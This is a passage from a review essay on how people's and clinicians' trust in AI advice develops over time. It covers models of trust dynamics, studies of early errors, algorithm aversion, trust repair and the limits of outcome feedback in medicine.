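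Twenty cases in one sitting give people little time to get to know a system. *Second chance for a first impression?* (2021), by Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues, spread the work over three sessions in a week and found that trust developed slowly and first impressions were strong. The doctoral thesis *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) includes a delivery-planning experiment with four sessions over two weeks, during which the system's performance changed. Across the thesis's studies, trust and reliance changed differently over time, and people did not always adapt well to changes in performance. They also grew more tolerant of a system's errors as they became familiar with it. The thesis treats this tolerance as a mixed blessing, because people may come to accept errors they should act on.

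*The Confidence Equation*, a paper in the *Journal of Management Studies*, describes an experiment on credit estimates in which experience with an AI also changed the judgements people made before seeing its advice. In each of 30 rounds over three sessions, participants made an estimate, saw the AI's suggestion and could then revise their answer. Their first estimates gradually became more like the AI's and their accuracy improved, although most kept giving weight to their own first impression.

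Weight of advice, the usual measure of reliance on numerical suggestions, can miss an AI's growing influence on people's first estimates. It is the fraction of the distance from the first estimate to the suggestion that a person moves. Suppose that in the first session someone estimates 40, sees a suggestion of 100 and settles on 70. Their weight of advice is one half. By the third session, the AI's earlier suggestions have raised their first estimate for a similar case to 80. They again see a suggestion of 100 and settle on 90. Their weight of advice is still one half, although the AI has now influenced their first estimate as well as their final answer. Doctors who used a dosing tool for a year could change in this way without any change in their weight of advice.

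### A formula for trust

Several of these patterns follow from one simple formula. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, represent a person's trust by two running totals, *a* for evidence in the system's favour and *b* for evidence against it:

trust = a / (a + b)

Each success adds a fixed amount to *a*, and each failure adds a fixed amount to *b*. The two amounts can differ, and each person has their own. The full model represents trust as a beta distribution, which is a spread of more and less likely values between 0 and 1. The formula gives the average of this distribution.

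A person who starts with *a* = 2 and *b* = 2 has a trust level, *a*/(*a* + *b*), of 2/4 = 0.50. Each success adds 1 to *a*, and each failure adds 2 to *b*. After four successes, *a* = 6 and trust is 6/8 = 0.75. One failure then raises *b* to 4, and trust drops to 6/10 = 0.60. Getting back to 12/16 = 0.75 takes six more successes, compared with the four it took to rise from 0.50 to 0.75.

The totals also account for inertia. If the same person has seen far more cases and has reached a = 60 and b = 20, trust is again 0.75, but a failure lowers it only to 60/82 = 0.73. The drop is about 0.02 instead of 0.15, although returning to exactly 0.75 still takes six successes.

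In the long run, the starting values stop mattering. If the system is right a fraction *r* of the time, trust in this example settles at r / (r + 2(1 − r)), which is 0.82 for a system that is 90% accurate and 0.54 for one that is 70% accurate. Someone who starts at 0.50 therefore ends up trusting the system more only if it is right more than two-thirds of the time. If they start at 0.60, roughly where participants started with the imperfect monitors in 2016, the break-even accuracy is 75%. This is close to where Yu and colleagues saw trust turn from falling to rising. The steps of 1 and 2 are only illustrative, so the match proves little, but it does show that such a threshold needs no special explanation, because one appears whenever people start with moderate trust and count failures more heavily than successes.

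Failures move trust further than successes, but this alone does not show bias. With a = 9 and b = 1, trust is 0.90. Even if successes and failures both add 1, a success raises trust by less than 0.01 and a failure lowers it by 0.08, because a failure is much more surprising in a system that is nearly always right. To show that people give failures extra weight, researchers have to estimate the amounts added for successes and failures separately. Guo and Yang did this and found that the amount was generally larger for failures.

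Guo and Yang's data came from 39 people who supervised four simulated drones and looked for threats in the drones' images over 100 trials, with automatic alerts that were 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. To predict one person's trust, they used the trust patterns of the other 38, that person's first ten ratings and one in every ten ratings after that. The typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two earlier models. They did not compare their formula with the simplest forecast, that trust stays at the person's last rating, which might do nearly as well for people whose trust hardly changes.

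The formula fitted most participants, but some people's trust swung up and down far more than it predicted. Guo and Yang call them oscillators. Four others, whom they call disbelievers, reported almost no trust throughout, however well the alerts performed. An average trust score for a hospital's clinicians could hide both groups.

### If recent cases count most

In the beta model, final trust depends only on how many events of each kind occur, not on their order. Five errors lead to the same final trust whether they occur in the first week or the last. If the timing of early errors has a lasting effect of its own, as some experiments suggest, the model doesn't account for it.

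A common alternative gives the latest case a fixed share of the weight:

new trust = old trust + k × (outcome − old trust)

The outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and *k* sets how far each case moves trust. With k = 0.2, the latest case has a weight of 0.2, the one before it 0.16, the one before that 0.128, and so on. The table shows trust under both rules, starting at 0.75, through one failure and six successes.

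| Event | Trust in the beta model | Trust when recent cases count most |
|---|---|---|
| Before the failure | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Failure | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1st success | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 2nd success | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| 3rd success | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| 4th success | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| 5th success | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| 6th success | 0.75 | 0.90 |

The failure lowers trust by the same amount under both rules, but when recent cases count most, trust recovers after three successes instead of six. But trust also never stabilizes under this rule. If trust is at 0.75, an error lowers it by 0.15, whether it occurs on the fifth case or the thousandth.

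The term in brackets is the gap between what happened and what the person expected, so the same success raises trust more in someone who expected a failure. *Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations* (2025) studied online participants who tried to detect deepfakes with AI advice. Its modelling supports this general idea, suggesting that people adjust their trust according to their expectations as well as the outcomes.

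The inertia that Yu and colleagues observed fits the beta model better. But their monitors had fixed accuracy, so it made sense for trust to settle, and Guo and Yang also assume that a system's ability stays constant. The accuracy of hospital software may change. For example, a detector might be right in 90 of its first 100 cases and then, after the hospital replaces a scanner, in only half. Under the beta model with the steps used above, trust is about 0.81 at the changeover and still about 0.71 twenty cases later. If recent cases count most, trust falls on average from 0.90 to about 0.50 over the same twenty cases. Inertia keeps people from overreacting to one bad case, but it also makes them slow to notice that a good system has become less accurate.

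### Many ratings do not move at all

Both formulas imply that trust changes a little after every case, but the ratings people give usually don't. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 American adults recruited online worked with a simulated assistant on ten cases each of grammar checking, trip planning and questions about pictures. In every case, participants either let the assistant answer or answered themselves, found out whether the assistant was right, and then estimated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right next time. This estimate is narrower than trust, but it covers the part of learned trust that should follow the evidence most closely.

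The researchers compared each revision with the one Bayes' rule would require. To measure how firmly each person held their opening belief, they asked what the person would think after one right answer or one wrong one. If an opening belief of 50% is worth ten earlier cases, for example, one right answer should raise it to 6/11, or about 55%. On average, people revised their beliefs in the right direction but only about half as far as the rule required.

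That average is misleading because people mostly left their estimates unchanged and occasionally made a substantial revision. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed the 7,200 estimates and found that 67.3% were identical to the previous one and 76.4% differed from it by less than five points. People's revisions were 0.49 times the size that Bayes' rule required across all the estimates, but 0.95 times among the estimates that changed.

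Rounding can make steady learning look like no learning after some cases and a leap after others, so people's reported beliefs don't show that they learn almost perfectly whenever they pay attention. Suppose a perfect Bayesian starts with a belief of 50%, held as firmly as if it rested on ten earlier cases, and always rounds answers to the nearest ten. After one success the belief is 54.5% and the answer stays at 50. After a second it is 58% and the answer jumps to 60. The person appears to have learned nothing from the first case and a lot from the second, though the belief rose by about four points each time. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether an unchanged answer reflects a fixed belief, a small change that the person did not bother to report, or boredom with the slider.

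Some people, however, do not seem to have learned. Participants who never changed their estimate of the assistant's accuracy within any of the three tasks began with about the same average error as everyone else, roughly 30 percentage points. By the end of a task, the others had cut their error to 21 points, while theirs was still 30, even though the feedback they saw contradicted their beliefs just as much. The size of the surprise was the best predictor of a change in an estimate. AI literacy, enjoyment of thinking and general trust in automation did not predict whose estimates stayed the same throughout a task.

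These results suggest that the smooth curves in the other experiments may be averages of sudden individual drops. If ten people each drop from 6 to 3 on a trust scale, but at ten different moments, their average falls gradually even though no one's trust did. A clinician whose rating stays at 5 after a bad miss may still have noticed it, and one more miss could lower the rating to 2.

People who thought the assistant was more accurate were more likely to let it answer. Among people who thought it equally accurate, those who were more confident in themselves were less likely to do so.

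Beliefs also carried over from one task to the next. When someone finished a task with a 10-point higher estimate of the assistant's accuracy, they began the next about 3 points higher, even though the assistant was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on trips and 90% on pictures. Some of this could be optimism, since people who give generous estimates in one task will probably do so in the next, although the researchers allowed for stable differences between people. The assistant's actual accuracy in the earlier task also predicted the next opening estimate in an analysis that left out the person's own belief.

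Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over of trust from one task to another as irrational. That seems too strict, because a system that is good at one task may well be better than average at another. The risk is that people carry over too much trust. Hospitals increasingly have general-purpose assistants that draft letters, summarise records and suggest diagnoses in the same window. A doctor can check a letter at a glance but not a diagnosis. If doctors behave like these participants, their trust in the diagnoses will depend partly on the quality of the letters.

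## Do early errors leave a lasting mark, and can trust recover?

A new detector may make most of its mistakes in its first weeks at a hospital, before engineers have adjusted it to the local scanners. How much this affects clinicians' trust a year later depends on how they weigh old errors against newer results. A bad first impression would last only if early errors counted for more than late ones, and neither the beta model nor the rule that favours recent cases gives early errors more weight. Few of the experiments on this question tested clinicians.

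### Good and bad sessions in different orders

Tolmeijer and colleagues asked people recruited online to find a home for someone moving to the Dutch city of Delft. Each search offered 12 houses, and only one met all the requirements, such as a maximum rent or a supermarket nearby. Participants could look through the houses themselves or ask an intelligent system to propose one. They could check the proposal against the requirements before submitting it, and they earned a small bonus for the right house. They did two searches in each of three sessions, two days apart, and answered a trust questionnaire after every session.

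Within a session, the system's advice was either always right or always wrong. Between 24 and 26 of the 201 participants worked through each of the eight possible orders of good and bad sessions.

When participants opened a suggestion, they submitted it 62% of the time in good sessions and 15% of the time in bad ones. They evidently noticed most of the bad advice, which is easier to do with a list of requirements than with an X-ray. Trust fell when a bad session followed a good one. Among people who had a bad first session and then two good ones, trust rose after each good session, although the researchers had predicted it would not recover.

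Tolmeijer and colleagues' conclusion that a good first impression does more for trust than later repair is less well supported than it looks. People who got good advice only in the first of three sessions had higher average trust than people who got it only in the last, but the average covered all three sessions, and someone who starts well spends more of the study with high trust. The table shows this with the beta model, in which trust starts at 0.50 (*a* = *b* = 2) and each session adds 1 to *a* if it is good or to *b* if it is bad.

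| Order of sessions | After session 1 | After session 2 | After session 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, bad, bad | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Bad, bad, good | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.39 |

Final trust is the same for both orders, but the averages differ by 0.12. A model in which first impressions have no special effect therefore produces the same result as the experiment. It also produces the recovery. After a bad session and then two good ones, trust in the model goes from 0.40 to 0.50 to 0.57. When the order is good, bad, good, it goes from 0.60 to 0.50 to 0.57, ending slightly below its level after the first session. Participants who had that order showed a similar shortfall, though it was small enough to be due to chance.

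A better test is whether people still asked the system for help at the start of the third session, before seeing any of that session's advice. The next table is calculated from the published usage rates and combines groups whose first two sessions were the same.

| Sessions 1 and 2 | People | Asked for help in first search of session 1 | Asked for help in first search of session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
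| Good, good | 51 | 73% | 75% |
| Good, bad | 50 | 70% | 58% |
| Bad, good | 52 | 69% | 65% |
| Bad, bad | 48 | 63% | 48% |

People who had a bad session and then a good one asked slightly more often than people who had them the other way round, 65% compared with 58%. If a bad start did lasting damage to trust, they should have asked less often, so these figures don't support that idea. However, the gap is only a few people and could easily be chance, and asking is a weak sign of trust because it took one click.

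### People who can recognise the errors

Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, found clearer signs of a lasting first impression, but only among people who knew the subject. They recruited 111 participants. Fifty-five had studied entomology at university for at least a year, and the other 56, mostly computing students, knew little or nothing about it. Each participant saw 40 photographs of insects, spiders and similar animals. Each photograph came with a label from a simulated classifier and a highlighted area to explain the label. Nineteen labels were right and 21 were wrong. About half of the participants saw all the correct labels first, and the rest saw all the wrong ones first. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 after every five photographs.

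Among trained participants who saw the correct labels first, trust started high and fell as the errors appeared. Those who saw the wrong labels first began with low trust, and the 19 correct labels that followed raised it only slightly. One of them noticed the improvement but had already given up on the system because "the misidentifications it made were too scandalous". Of the 27 people in this group, 11 expressed strong distrust afterwards and only 8 said their trust had increased.

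Average trust in this experiment has the same flaw as in the housing study, but participants' final estimates of the classifier's accuracy do not, because everyone had seen the same 40 labels by then. Trained participants still gave higher estimates if the correct labels had come first. The evidence on final trust is less clear, since the effect of order on a questionnaire at the end fell just short of significance (p = 0.055).

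The order of the labels made no detectable difference to the novices, who overestimated the classifier's accuracy either way, probably because they could not tell which labels were wrong. An error can damage trust only if the user notices it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who got no feedback found a model that had always been wrong as persuasive as one that had always been right.

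If clinicians behave the same way, a poor start will reduce consultants' trust in a system more than trainees'. But no hospital would keep a product that began with 21 errors in a row, and an expert who saw them could reasonably conclude that the product was broken. The experiment does not show that two or three early errors would have a similar effect.

Other studies of timing disagree. Indiana University's *Reducing Polarization through Generative AI*, a project page, reports that early errors reduce trust more than late ones, even if the system is accurate afterwards. But a 2025 conference abstract on the Berlin University Alliance website reports higher trust after an early error than after a late one. The timing of the error made no significant difference to how closely people followed the advice, perhaps because many of them had not noticed the error.

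The findings may conflict partly because of when researchers measure trust. When people fill in a questionnaire at the end of a session, a late error is still fresh in their minds, but they have had time to get over an early one. To tell a lasting effect from a passing reaction, researchers would have to measure trust again after both the early-error and late-error groups had seen the same long run of good results.

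Trust can also return even when the system does not improve. In *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024), participants rated a robot that helps people bathe. Their ratings of its reliability and competence fell when it first made errors, then rose almost to their starting level even though the errors continued. The researchers could not explain this, but suggested that people may have seen the mistakes as minor. If people get used to errors, recovered trust is not always a good sign.

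### Algorithm aversion

Seeing a machine make a mistake may damage trust more than seeing a person make the same one. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) tested this in five studies with 2,367 people, who were either visitors to a university laboratory or online workers. The title is the researchers' term for the tendency to choose a human forecaster over a more accurate algorithm.

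In the first study, 361 participants played admissions officers and used application data to predict how real business students had ranked among their classmates. Before the main task, some participants saw how a statistical model did on 15 students, some made 15 forecasts themselves and learned the results, some did both, and some did neither. They then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or their own for ten more students.

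The model was more accurate than people in all five studies, but participants who had seen its results were less likely to choose it than those who had not. This was true even in the two studies on predicting air travel, where participants' errors were almost twice as large as the model's. Across the five studies, 83% of participants who saw both human and model forecasts saw the model do better, but they were still among the least likely to bet on it.

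In the first study, average confidence in the model was about 3.1 out of 5 among people who had not seen its results and 2.6 among those who had. Seeing their own forecasts fail did not significantly lower people's confidence in themselves.

The fall in confidence is not irrational in itself. The model came within five percentile points of the right answer less than one time in five, and participants who had not seen it perform knew only that it was supposed to be sophisticated. Participants who had seen both the model's results and their own were about equally confident in each, but most made the mistake of betting on themselves, even though they were wrong more often than the model.

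Participants also had to accept the model's forecasts for all ten students or none, which is a stricter choice than most decisions in medicine. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. Clinicians can normally adjust the output of decision support, which may make them more tolerant of its errors.

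Experiments with repeated use also suggest that seeing an error need not reduce trust permanently. In the drinking-glass experiments by Yu and colleagues, trust in the more accurate monitors rose although participants saw every mistake. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021), participants who learned the outcomes of their predictions trusted the AI more over time. Their trust dropped temporarily right after its advice had misled them, and their next prediction tended to be less accurate.

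These participants kept seeing the system's results after it made an error, whereas Dietvorst and colleagues asked for a choice and then gave no further feedback. This difference could matter in a hospital, because a radiologist who stops opening an optional tool after two bad weeks will not see it improve. Early errors could therefore have a lasting effect even on someone who weighs all evidence equally. A system that displays its result on every scan gives the radiologist more chances to reconsider.

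### What could repair trust

Better performance has the clearest support as a way to repair trust. In the housing study, trust rose over two sessions in which the system performed well. But this repair is slow, and it works only if people keep using the system and can tell that it has improved.

An apology is quicker but seems to do little. According to the company OwnYourAI's summary of two experiments, a simple apology from an AI after an error did not significantly restore people's confidence in its advice or their reliance on it. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration*, a review from December 2025, covers two studies in which patients felt that a person can learn from a mistake but an AI system cannot grow in the same way. This may explain the result, because an apology is partly a promise to do better, and people have little reason to believe it if they expect the software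 to repeat the mistake. A hospital should not want an apology to restore trust if the error rate stays the same.

An explanation of the error could be more useful. Some of the apologies that OwnYourAI describes blamed outside causes, such as a lack of similar images in the information given to the AI. Clinicians would benefit most from learning where the same error is likely to recur. If the manufacturer explains that a detector missed a nodule because it performs badly behind the heart, a radiologist can check that area more carefully and keep trusting the detector elsewhere. In Lee and See's terms, the radiologist's trust would become more specific. This is a reasonable hope, but the experiments on clinicians described below did not test it.

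The manufacturer can also announce an update that corrects the fault. Clinicians then have less reason to distrust the system for its old errors, but also less reason to rely on its old successes, because a change that helps the detector find more nodules may also cause more false alarms. They should become less certain of their opinion, good or bad, and pay close attention to the first cases after the update. An announcement that only encourages them to trust the new version could make them less careful when they know least about it.

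### Clinicians after a visible error

There is very little evidence on clinicians. The study closest to the laboratory experiments on trust over time is *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026). The researchers recruited 59 nurses and 9 physicians through an online panel and gave them 21 short written cases, each with a diagnosis and recommendation from a language model. Participants accepted or rejected the recommendation, rated their trust in it on three questions, each from 1 to 7, and then learned whether it was correct. The first four recommendations were correct and the next two were wrong; in total, 11 of the 21 were wrong.

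Half of the participants worked through one series of cases and half through another. In the first series, average trust rose from 5.04 to 5.38 over the four correct recommendations, dropped to 3.56 at the first wrong one and ended at 3.21. In the second series, average trust started at 4.80, dropped to 3.54 at the same point and ended at 4.32.

Participants gave each rating before they learned whether the recommendation was correct, so the sharp drop was not a reaction to finding out that it was wrong. They probably found the advice less plausible, although 28 of the 68 accepted it. Over the whole study, participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations and did not accept about one in six of the correct ones.

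The later ratings are better evidence of whether errors had a lasting effect. After the researchers adjusted for whether each recommendation was correct, trust declined by about 0.06 points per case in the first series, or roughly one point over the study, but did not decline in the second. The two series differed in their cases, their time limits and the position of some later errors, so the study does not show why only one group lost trust. It also had no comparison group with fewer errors. At case 17, when the advice was correct in both series, 53 of the 68 participants accepted it, so the earlier errors had not made most of them reject good advice.

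*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) reports that trust in an AI fell among 40 radiographers and 54 radiography students tested in 2021. Each was assigned three X-ray examinations of the arm or hand, with the AI's heat maps and diagnoses. The AI was right on only 12 of the study's 21 examinations. On a scale from 0 to 5, average trust fell from 3.9 to 3.2 among the radiographers and from 4.1 to 3.4 among the students. Sixteen of the 94 participants gave no final rating, which makes the averages harder to compare.

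Rainey and colleagues never showed the radiographers the correct answers, so the radiographers could judge the AI only by its heat maps and by whether it agreed with their own reading. Without AI help, they were correct about 57% of the time, almost exactly as often as the AI. The AI was therefore probably right in some of the disagreements that lowered their trust.

Experiments with pharmacists show in more detail how trust changes after particular errors. The pharmacists used AI that checks whether a bottle contains the right pills. In *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust* (2026), the AI sometimes rejected a correctly filled bottle. This lowered trust most when the alert appeared after the pharmacist had accepted the bottle, and less when the AI's result was visible from the start. An alert that interrupts a correct decision is an obvious error, and in practice the pharmacist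 would also have to check the bottle again. One pharmacist in a related experiment, however, preferred too many warnings to a system that approves the wrong drug.

That experiment, *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust* (2025), also found that when the screen showed how uncertain the AI was, pharmacists' trust in one case depended less on their trust in the case before. They seemed to judge each recommendation more on its own evidence. This could make the effect of a single error fade sooner, though the experiment did not follow pharmacists over weeks of work.

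In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) reviewed 140 studies, 57 of which measured trust. They write that trust can collapse after clinicians see errors, but cite only two studies as evidence: Rainey and colleagues' study and a simulation of intensive care. "Collapse" seems too strong for the radiographers in Rainey's study, whose trust fell by 0.7 points on a 0–5 scale and stayed above the midpoint.

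The review by Strong and colleagues reports no findings on how clinicians respond when a manufacturer updates a model. Hospitals could begin to study this with their existing logs by comparing how often clinicians overrode a system in the weeks before and after an announced update. Hospitals would also need to know how often the system's advice was correct in each period, since clinicians might override it less simply because they believed the announcement.

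## Can clinicians learn how reliable a system is from experience?

To learn from experience how far to trust a system, clinicians need outcome feedback, which tells them after a decision whether the advice was correct. The feedback has to come while they still remember the case, and it has to reflect the quality of the advice rather than the treatment or luck. Participants who checked drinking glasses in a study by Yu and colleagues got such feedback within seconds, but clinicians often get it late or never.

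### Outcomes that arrive late, or only for some patients

In *Pneumonia diagnosis performance in the emergency department* (2024), clinicians said they often heard nothing more about a patient unless the patient came back because treatment had failed. They also looked up the records of patients they were curious or worried about. A doctor might send a patient home after software advises against a diagnosis of pneumonia. If the patient recovers, or gets worse and goes to another hospital, the doctor never learns whether the advice was right.

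The advice can also affect which errors clinicians discover. When a nodule detector flags an X-ray, the radiologist may order a CT scan and soon find out about a false alarm. If both the detector and the radiologist miss a cancer, it may not be discovered for a year or more, unless the patient has another scan in the meantime. If the detector raises 60 false alarms and misses 5 cancers in 1,000 X-rays, the radiologist might learn of all 60 false alarms and none of the misses, and could easily conclude that the detector flags X-rays too readily.

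Even with unbiased feedback, learning would be slow. If a radiologist learns the outcome of 100 cases and the detector was right in 90 of them, a 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 83% to 94%. If only one case in ten has a clear outcome, the radiologist needs 1,000 cases to learn this much.

Doctors' decisions about whom to test can make a system look better than it is. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) examines deep-learning models that read electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. The models look for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart muscle. Doctors can confirm it only by threading a catheter into the heart's arteries, which they do for a minority of patients.

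The researchers trained three models on patients who had undergone this test. They measured performance with the AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who has the outcome than to one who does not. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5. Among patients with catheter results, the models had AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.77 for predicting who would need a stent or bypass. Among untested patients, their AUROCs for predicting serious heart problems or death within 30 days were only 0.38 to 0.48. These problems are an imperfect sign of a missed diagnosis, but an AUROC below 0.5 means that the models tended to give higher scores to the patients at lower risk.

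An invented example shows how this can happen. Of 1,000 patients with a normal ECG, 50 have a dangerous narrowing that the ECG does not show. Doctors test 40 of these 50 because of their symptoms or blood results, and 40 of the other 950. Half of the 80 tested patients have the narrowing, compared with 10 of the 920 untested patients, or about 1%. A model trained only on the tested patients learns that a normal ECG is a danger sign. Schubert and colleagues did not study clinicians, but a cardiologist who judged such a model by catheter results alone would see the same biased sample and might trust the model for all patients.

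In intensive care, a treatment decision can make it impossible to know how the patient would otherwise have fared. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, analysed the records of 2,497 patients who had survived a cardiac arrest long enough to reach hospital. For 1,429 of them (57%), nobody can know whether they would have recovered with continued treatment, because doctors had withdrawn or limited life support or another crisis, such as organ failure, had intervened. If software predicts that a patient will not wake up and doctors therefore withdraw life support, the patient's death will match the prediction whether or not it was right.

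For each of these patients, three to five experts had estimated the chance of recovery if treatment had continued. Shen and colleagues treat these estimates as informed guesses, because experts can disagree about a patient and no later event can show whose estimate was correct. A doctor who disagrees with software about such a patient may never learn which was right.

### Students who did and did not learn the answers

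To find out how much outcome feedback matters, researchers have to give it to some people and withhold it from others. Jones, Wong and colleagues did this with lay users in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, which reports four experiments. In the third, 420 American undergraduates answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, then got advice on five of them. Some discussed each of the five for up to five minutes with OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5, while others saw only a one-line hint.

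The researchers decided which answer the model would support. On the first four questions, it supported either the right answer every time or the wrong answer every time. About half of the students found out the correct answer after each question. The fifth question was the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the model always supported a wrong answer to it. The table shows how many students switched to that answer.

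| Type of advice | Feedback on earlier questions | Model had always been right | Model had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint | No | 19% | 16% |

With feedback, students in the conversation groups followed the previously helpful model about three times as often as the unhelpful one. Without feedback, they followed the unhelpful model slightly more often, but chance could explain the difference. Students given feedback therefore learned how reliable the model had been, but they did not rely on it appropriately. The last piece of advice was always wrong, so the 67% who followed the helpful model were overrelying on it. They answered incorrectly because they had learned that the model was usually right.

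Students without feedback noticed some of the errors. When the model disagreed with them on the first four questions, it persuaded them in 81% of conversations if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. But students who resisted a model's false arguments did not become more sceptical of it. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students were sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the model was unreliable.

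Feedback did not stop many students from following an inaccurate model when they were unsure of their own answers. In the first experiment, 123 students got feedback throughout, and the last question was one they had answered with little confidence. After the model had been wrong all four times, 61% still adopted its answer. The researchers estimated that about 40% of such students would have switched by chance. Students who worked with this model rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7.

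Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in language models and then lose it rather than gain more. In their fourth experiment, which used adults recruited online and the newer GPT-5, the model persuaded participants in 83% of the first disagreements. By the last question, it persuaded them in 90% of disagreements if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. But the 83% is inflated, because most of the model's first arguments were true, compared with half of its last ones. When the researchers compared questions on which the model was equally likely to be right, a good record raised its success rate from 74% to 90%. People can therefore gain trust as well as lose it, though they start with a lot.

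### Physicians who saw their patients recover

Physicians do not always learn from outcomes, even when they see them immediately. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) analysed the decisions of 223 people who had told the survey platform Prolific that they worked as doctors, 105 in one experiment and 118 in another. Each treated 60 imaginary patients with a made-up disease. An "AI" had labelled 30 patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity, but the labels were meaningless. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

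In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each type of patient from 0 to 100. The researchers defined the correct rating as the difference between the two recovery rates, which was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the programmed recovery rates and the average share of patients who got the drug.

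| | Working drug, high sensitivity | Working drug, low sensitivity | Useless drug, high sensitivity | Useless drug, low sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients given the drug | 89% | 56% | 78% | 37% |
| Average effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 67.6 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected recoveries among all 30 patients | 19 | 14 | 21 | 21 |
| Expected recoveries among those given the drug | 19 | 12 | 16 | 8 |

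The physicians followed the labels when deciding whom to treat and still believed them after 60 outcomes. But their decisions had produced misleading evidence. In the first experiment, patients labelled highly sensitive recovered more often because more of them got the drug. The labels looked right unless a physician compared treated patients only with other treated patients. In the second experiment, recovery was equally common under both labels, but the physicians saw about twice as many treated patients recover in the "highly sensitive" group. Anyone who counted these recoveries without dividing by the number of patients treated would have believed the label.

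Vinas and colleagues say that the physicians struggled to learn from evidence that contradicted the AI. This is partly unfair, because each physician had only weak evidence against the labels. In the first experiment, the average physician gave the drug to about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other. In groups this small, chance alone could make the recovery rates differ by up to about 28 percentage points in either direction, so a physician could still believe in a modest difference without ignoring the data.

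The high ratings of the useless drug are harder to defend, because the average physician withheld it from about 25 patients, most of whom recovered anyway. Some physicians may have reported how often treated patients recovered instead of how much the drug helped. The average ratings for "highly sensitive" patients were close to 70 in both experiments, which is the percentage of treated patients who recovered. This would explain the high ratings but not why they differed between the labels.

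The researchers also acknowledge that the physicians may have deferred to the AI for good reasons. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, nobody told them whether the AI had been validated, and their training encourages them to follow established classifications. Anonymous internet users had made the same mistakes in an earlier version of the task that did not attribute the labels to an AI. The physicians' errors may therefore reflect how people use labels in general rather than a particular trust in AI. In the first experiment, neither the physicians' attitudes to AI nor their opinion of this system detectably affected how often they gave the drug.

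### Lower trust without rejection

The nurses and physicians studied by Choudhury and colleagues had an easier task in one respect, because they saw after each case whether the AI's recommendation was correct. They gained 10 points for accepting correct advice or rejecting wrong advice, and lost 10 for doing the opposite. They still accepted half of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16% of the correct ones.

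The participants treated good and bad advice differently. Their decisions were right in 942 of 1,428 cases (66%), whereas rejecting all the advice would have been right in 52%. They also rated their trust in each recommendation before learning whether it was correct, and rated wrong recommendations about 0.77 points lower than correct ones on a scale from 1 to 7, after adjustment for other differences.

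Trust can fall by this much without changing a decision, because trust is rated on a scale and the decision is yes or no. Suppose a nurse accepts any recommendation that she trusts at 3.5 or more. If she rates a correct recommendation at 4.8 and a wrong one at 4.0, she accepts both, even though she found the wrong one less convincing. Some people may also accept advice they doubt because they have no better answer. The students who rated a model as unreliable and then adopted its answer showed the same gap between trust and decision.

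There is little sign that the feedback helped participants recognise errors. They accepted 41% of the first wrong recommendations they saw and 51% of the later ones. The gap between their trust in correct and wrong advice also did not detectably widen over the session. Some later errors may have been harder to spot, so these results do not rule out learning. In an exploratory analysis, the gap was larger among participants with more than ten years' experience and smaller for cases they found difficult, which suggests that recognising errors depended partly on medical knowledge.

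Several features of the study limit what it can show about clinical practice. Nurses made up 87% of the participants, and they do not usually make primary care diagnoses on their own. The cases were short vignettes that the researchers drafted with GPT-4 and a 2010 textbook. The AI was right in only 10 of 21 cases, which is much worse than a hospital would expect from a product it bought.

Participants in one of the two series had 45 seconds per case and left 50 decisions unrecorded, which Choudhury and colleagues counted as rejections. Excluding these decisions, participants accepted 52% of wrong recommendations and rejected 13% of correct ones. This hardly changes the conclusion about overreliance, but some of the apparent underreliance may come from participants running out of time.

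Choudhury and colleagues contrast their result with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, who relied little on AI advice overall but relied on it more when it was correct. The dermatologists judged images in their own field, whereas most of the nurses were working outside their usual role.

### Why the results differ

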